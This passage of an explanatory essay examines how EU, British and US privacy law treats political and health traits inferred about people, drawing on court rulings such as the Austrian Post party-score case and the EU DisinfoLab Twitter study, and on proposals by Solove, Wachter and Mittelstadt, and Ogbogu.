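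In the next case, Meta had recorded its users' visits to other websites and linked them to their accounts. According to the ruling reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, this counts as processing sensitive data if the visits could reveal a protected trait, as visits to a political party's website might. Clicking a Like button on such a site does not make the information "manifestly public" unless the user has knowingly chosen to show it to an unlimited number of people.

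In the third case, a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because the customers had not explicitly consented to the use of their health data. The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024) judgment classed the names, addresses and products in the orders as health data, because someone could draw conclusions about a person's health from them by "collation or deduction". The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), adds that this applies even if the medicine is only probably for the customer and might be for someone else.

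Under the judgment, the prohibition in Article 9 also covers wrong guesses. The judges wrote that it applies "irrespective of its stated purpose and the accuracy of the information", so both labels beside Dana's username are sensitive data. Their reason was the risk to the person. An employer who reads "depression, 0.6" may turn Dana down whether or not she is ill.

It is less clear whether the posts themselves count as sensitive data, because the three rulings do not set a minimum strength for the evidence. An order for a medicine is strong evidence that somebody needs it, while a question about Rivian tires is very weak evidence of how somebody votes. If any text that helps a program guess someone's politics were sensitive, a forum would need an Article 9 exception to store almost any long comment history. The article *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* warns that the pharmacy ruling may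 have unintended consequences for companies that process data, and this could be one of them.

Dana's posts are public, but the exception for data people have made public covers only what they chose to publish, which in her case was a remark about tires and not how she votes. The CJEU read the exception narrowly in October 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned his homosexuality at a public panel discussion. The judges ruled that this remark did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation to personalise advertisements.

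### Austrian Post's party scores

The fullest legal test of a political guess involved no posts at all. From 2017, Austrian Post, a listed company in which the state holds a majority, calculated how interested individual Austrians were likely to be in advertising from five political parties. Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2021), described the method:

1. Polling firms asked anonymous participants about their interest in election advertising, and about their age, education, income and place of residence.
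2. The company divided the population into marketing groups with similar characteristics.
3. It used the polls and regional election results to estimate each group's interest in each party.
4. It placed named people in these groups and gave them the group's scores, which ranged from "very low" to "very high".

The database might therefore list someone as "Greens: high, Freedom Party: very low", although the company knew nothing about that person's opinions. The company sold the scores to political parties without asking the people it had scored.

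Journalists reported the sales in January 2019. Austrian Post then promised to delete the data, which covered about 2.2 million customers (*Austrian Post Office to delete customers' political data*, 2019). In February, the Austrian regulator concluded that the company had unlawfully processed political opinions (EDPB, *Austrian Data Protection Authority finalises investigation into Österreichische Post AG*, 2019).

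Austrian Post argued in court that the scores described anonymous groups rather than individuals. If a group average were personal data, it said, then published election results would be too, because anyone can use them to guess how a neighbour votes. The VwGH answered that election results do not contain anybody's name, while the company had attached each score to a named person. This made the score information about that person, whether or not it was correct.

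The company also objected that data cannot "reveal" a political opinion unless it came from the person's own words or conduct. On this point the judges adopted the reasoning of Austria's Supreme Court, which had ruled on the same scores in April 2021. Article 9 exists largely to prevent discrimination, and people can discriminate against someone for an opinion they merely suspect, so a presumed opinion needs the same protection as an actual one. The judges added that even low scores for every party reveal a political attitude, because indifference to all parties is itself a political attitude.

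The Supreme Court also accepted that data do not become sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions about politics from them. The party score attached to a person was unlawful, but the court did not decide whether using that person's address and age to calculate it was unlawful too. By the same logic, Dana's post about tires would be ordinary data and the label "Democrat, 0.7" would be sensitive. This boundary is more workable than one that depends on what a program could infer from the post.

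In a later Austrian case, a lower court relied on the party-score cases to bring the statistical inputs of a credit score under the GDPR, but the higher court disagreed, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. General statistics can therefore fall outside the GDPR even when a company uses them to score people.

Punishing the company took almost seven years. The regulator fined it €18 million in October 2019. A court cancelled the proceedings, but the VwGH revived them, and a new decision in December 2024 set the fine at €16 million. In June 2026 the court reduced it to €13 million, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*. The final fine is about €6 for each person profiled, though it also covered unlawful use of data on how often people received parcels.

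The company's data protection staff had reviewed the scores in advance and wrongly concluded that they were not personal data, so nobody checked whether they were sensitive. The VwGH (2026) considered this grossly negligent but counted the review in the company's favour when it set the fine.

The people in the database have found it harder to get compensation. One man sued for €1,000 after the company linked him to the far-right Freedom Party, according to Compliance Week's *Experts*. The CJEU ruled in May 2023 that claimants must prove a GDPR breach caused them damage, but that the damage need not meet any threshold of seriousness, Agence Europe reported. Proving damage is difficult for people who never learn who bought their scores or what the buyers did with them.

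### EU DisinfoLab's political map of Twitter

A Belgian case is closer to text classification, and the defendants had a stronger justification. In July 2018, *Le Monde* revealed that Alexandre Benalla, a member of President Macron's staff, had been filmed hitting a protester. French Twitter users posted heavily about the scandal. EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian organisation that studies disinformation, wanted to know whether activists or false accounts were inflating the number of tweets.

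*Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), a ruling by the Belgian regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, describes how the organisation's study used data on 55,000 Twitter accounts and sorted more than 3,300 of them into four political communities. One was close to the conservative Republicans and opponents of same-sex marriage, one to the far-right National Rally, and one to the left-wing party La France insoumise. The fourth combined the media with supporters of Macron's party, so a reporter could share a label with a party activist. According to its description, the left-wing group included "some false positives".

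Critics questioned the study before it appeared. To show that the work was sound, the organisation and one of its volunteer researchers posted spreadsheets of the underlying data online, including users' names and profile biographies. One file listed the classified accounts. The French regulator received more than 240 complaints and requests for information, many from people who had not agreed to any political profiling.

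The defendants replied that the tweets were public, that many users had chosen pseudonyms, and that the work was both journalism and science. The regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, accepted that one project can be both. European law lets countries relax data protection rules to protect free expression, and the regulator decided that people need not be professional journalists to benefit. But researchers still need a legal ground for using the data and must reduce the risk to the people they study, for instance by replacing names with codes.

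Publishing the spreadsheets without such precautions was hard to defend. The regulator fined the organisation €2,700, and Enforcement Tracker lists Article 9 among the provisions breached. It also fined the researcher €1,200, according to a separate entry in the database. Both fines were small and came three and a half years after the files went online.

The decision could offer some reassurance to researchers who infer political leaning from public posts, because it leaves room for such work in the public interest. It also weakens the common belief that anyone may reuse a public tweet for any purpose. The study's readers needed to know the size of each political community, but not who its members were.

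### Seeing and challenging a score

The GDPR also gives people rights over ordinary personal data, including toxicity records. Dana could ask the forum for a copy of every score stored with her username, since opinions and assessments about a person are personal data. The forum may keep the scores only as long as it needs them for its purpose. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit, so the forum would have to justify keeping a ten-year-old strike.

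A toxicity score is harder to correct because there is no record to check it against. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is more useful here. It requires online platforms that remove a post or suspend an account to give the user reasons and disclose whether they used automated tools. All but the smallest platforms must also offer a way to complain.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the CJEU applied this restriction to a German credit agency that produced scores but did not itself refuse loans. The court ruled that the score itself counted as a decision because banks relied on it so heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a company that sells employers a flag such as "threatening language" if employers reject nearly everyone it flags.

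### Political and medical labels in advertising

The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with special categories of data. Unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for consent. It applies only to showing advertisements, so the GDPR governs a platform that infers a user's politics for another purpose. The rule also covers only services that spread users' content to the public, so it may not cover a chatbot that shows advertisements beside a private conversation.

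According to Bekavac and Mayer, the act also requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling and to assess how their systems affect elections and fundamental rights. Approved researchers can request internal data from these platforms, which may be the best available way to find out whether X has switched on its political label for posts.

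Political advertisers face further rules under a 2024 EU regulation, which took effect in October 2025. They may use personal data to target people online only if the data came from the people targeted, who must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data is forbidden even with consent. A party could no longer lawfully target online advertisements with scores like Austrian Post's. Meta and Google called the rules unworkable and stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than apply them, so small parties lost a cheap way of reaching voters.

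In 2023 the European Commission itself broke the existing rules by targeting advertisements on X according to users' political and religious interests. The advertisements promoted a controversial draft law against child abuse material. The privacy group noyb complained, and in December 2024 the data protection supervisor for EU institutions found the targeting illegal. According to noyb, the supervisor issued only a reprimand because the Commission had already stopped. In *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024), a noyb spokesperson told Brussels Signal that such targeting was common in elections.

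### Gaps in the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has banned some systems that infer political opinions from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or physical behaviour. This ban does not cover inferences from text alone. The Act also bans some systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, and the European Commission's guidelines interpret that ban as limited to biometric data too.

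| What the software does | Banned? |
|---|---|
| Infers a person's politics from their face | Yes |
| Infers a person's politics from their posts | No |
| Infers an employee's stress from their voice | Yes, with exceptions for medical and safety uses |
| Infers an employee's stress from their typing rhythm | Yes, with the same exceptions |
| Infers an employee's stress from the words they type | No |

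This law may therefore bar an employer from measuring how Dana types but still allow it to analyse what she types. That is a strange result, because her words probably reveal more. The drafters were responding to doubts about whether faces and voices reliably show emotion, and to fears of mass surveillance by camera. Text analysis raises similar problems, but those are left to the GDPR.

One prohibition in the AI Act does apply to text. It bans scoring people over time on their social behaviour or predicted personality if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A forum could still suspend Dana for rude posts, but a landlord who rejected her because of a toxicity score might break this rule. The act also classes software that evaluates job applicants as high-risk, whatever data it uses, and so requires measures such as human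 oversight.

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus package. A leaked draft would have limited sensitive data to information that directly reveals a trait, which would have reversed much of the CJEU's case law on inferred traits and probably legalised many scores like Austrian Post's. The published proposal dropped that limit but kept a new exception for sensitive data that remains in AI systems despite their developers' efforts to keep it out. It would also delay the AI Act's high-risk rules. The proposed changes to the GDPR have no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve them.

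### Britain's test of intention

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but CJEU rulings made since the end of 2020 do not bind its courts. The British regulator, the ICO, says in its guidance that an inference is likely to be special category data if an organisation can draw it with reasonable certainty or sets out to draw it. The same is true if the organisation intends to treat someone differently because of the inference, however uncertain.

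Under this test, a campaign that runs a program to guess Dana's vote from her posts holds sensitive data, but a forum that merely stores the posts does not, even though the same program could be run on them. The ICO's approach avoids treating every long comment history as sensitive, but it depends on an organisation's intentions, which outsiders can rarely see. It could also miss a general embedding that encodes political leaning when nobody intended it to.

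The ICO's separate 2024 guidance on content moderation advises services to judge posts by their content where they can, and to use other information about the author only when they need it. This conflicts to some extent with what Hartmann and colleagues want, which is for toxicity classifiers to take the speaker into account. A service that needs to know a user's ethnicity to recognise a reclaimed slur would have to justify collecting that information.

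The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it more important in Britain whether an inferred trait counts as sensitive, or "special category", data. The act gives companies more freedom to let software alone make serious decisions about people, as long as they inform the person and offer human review. It keeps tight restrictions on decisions that rely on special category data.

### A patchwork in the United States

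The United States has no general federal privacy law, and its medical privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals and insurers but not online forums. State laws provide some of the missing protection, and they treat politics and health very differently.

California's privacy act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological tendencies. The state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that consumers can ask to see these inferences, even if the business drew them from public sources. If Dana lived in California, she could ask a company covered by the act whether it had labelled her a Democrat. She might find it harder to have the label deleted, because the act's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the business produced the label itself.

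California's list of sensitive information includes health, religion and union membership but omits political opinions. Most other state privacy laws omit them too. One reason may be that American parties have long had access to official voter files, which in many states record party registration. Campaigns would resist a law that classed a voter's party as sensitive.

Washington State gives inferred health data its strongest protection in the United States. Its My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers health information that a company has derived from other information, and specifically mentions inferences made by algorithms. A company must get consent to collect such data, unless it needs them to provide something the consumer asked for, and must get a separate signed authorisation to sell them. Consumers can sue over violations. The act would clearly cover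 Target's pregnancy predictions. But it excludes information that people have lawfully made available to the general public, so a company that inferred depression from Dana's public posts might argue that the act does not apply.

Other states have begun to address inferences directly. Colorado's rules require consent for certain "sensitive data inferences", including ones about health. Connecticut amended its law in 2025 to let people see the inferences a company has drawn about them. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer regulator, has relied on its general power over unfair business practices. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling labels about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views, derived from their phones' movements. This power covers political labels, which most state laws don't, but how often the commission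 uses it depends on who runs the commission.

Most of these laws do not apply to government agencies, whose monitoring programmes have the most serious consequences. The federal Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their right to free speech. But it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents, which excludes a student on a visa who could be deported over a post.

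### Solove's argument and the alternatives

Solove believes such repairs cannot succeed. In an October 2026 essay, he argues that inference undermines privacy law in two ways. Most privacy laws ask people to decide which data to share, but people cannot decide sensibly if a company can later deduce facts they never shared. The laws also reserve their strongest protection for sensitive data, but AI can derive sensitive facts from almost any collection of ordinary ones. Lawmakers must therefore either treat nearly all data as sensitive or ignore inferences and protect very little.

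The argument about consent convincingly describes how people behave. People who cannot predict what a language model will infer from their words, like the participants in Wang and Feamster's experiment, cannot give informed consent to those inferences. But Solove simplifies European law when he describes it as requiring people to opt in. The GDPR permits processing personal data on several legal grounds besides consent, and where it requires consent, agreement to one use does not cover another. Austrian Post could not have defended its scores by pointing out that its customers had willingly given it their addresses.

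His argument about sensitive data is strongest against laws that try to classify raw information, and weaker against a rule that applies to the label a classifier assigns. Nobody can list every purchase or remark that might suggest depression, but an inspector can search a database for a column called "depression". That search would miss a company that hid the same information in an embedding or a vaguely named "wellness score", so the inspector would also need to examine what the company's systems do with the data.

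In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove proposes regulating according to harm and risk instead of the type of data. Legality would then depend on what a company did with Dana's posts and how that could hurt her. An employer could not reject her for a suspected illness, whether the suspicion came from a medical file or from remarks about headaches. This approach fits the evidence that the same classifier can support a helpline or a blacklist.

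Harm to rejected applicants or to people who stop posting out of fear is often invisible, so a regulator that waited for proof of it would usually act too late. A database of political labels can look harmless until a different government obtains it, which is a good reason to forbid some labels before anyone misuses them. In the United States, limits on how data is used may conflict with the First Amendment. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing, because the law restricted speech.

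Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Before drawing a risky inference, a company would have to show why the data were an acceptable basis for it, why it needed the inference, and how reliable the method was. People could then challenge the result. The rule would stop many of the weak predictions that companies sell, since few sellers could show that their scores work on ordinary users. It would help less against accurate labels, unless regulators declared some purposes unacceptable however well the method worked. Companies might also object that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets.

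Ogbogu thinks the law should consider what a model can infer. Rights to see, correct or delete data are designed for data stored in a record, but a language model's ability to guess someone's politics is spread across billions of internal numbers. Attempts to remove information from a model also often leave traces. Ogbogu therefore proposes that organisations using large models audit whether the models can infer sensitive traits from ordinary conversations, and publish assessments that outsiders can check. He would also extend the legal definition of personal data to inferences, as some recent bills in Congress would.

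Audits would make public the figures that companies now keep to themselves, but a limit based on capability would be hard to set. Any model that understands language well can probably guess that someone who mentions waiting for a hook turn lives in Melbourne, and developers could not remove that ability without making the model worse at answering questions about Melbourne. A limit strict enough to have much effect would cover nearly every useful model. Auditors would also need texts by people whose politics and illnesses they already knew, so the audits would require a collection of sensitive data. A rule for organisations would do little about an individual who runs a downloaded model at home.
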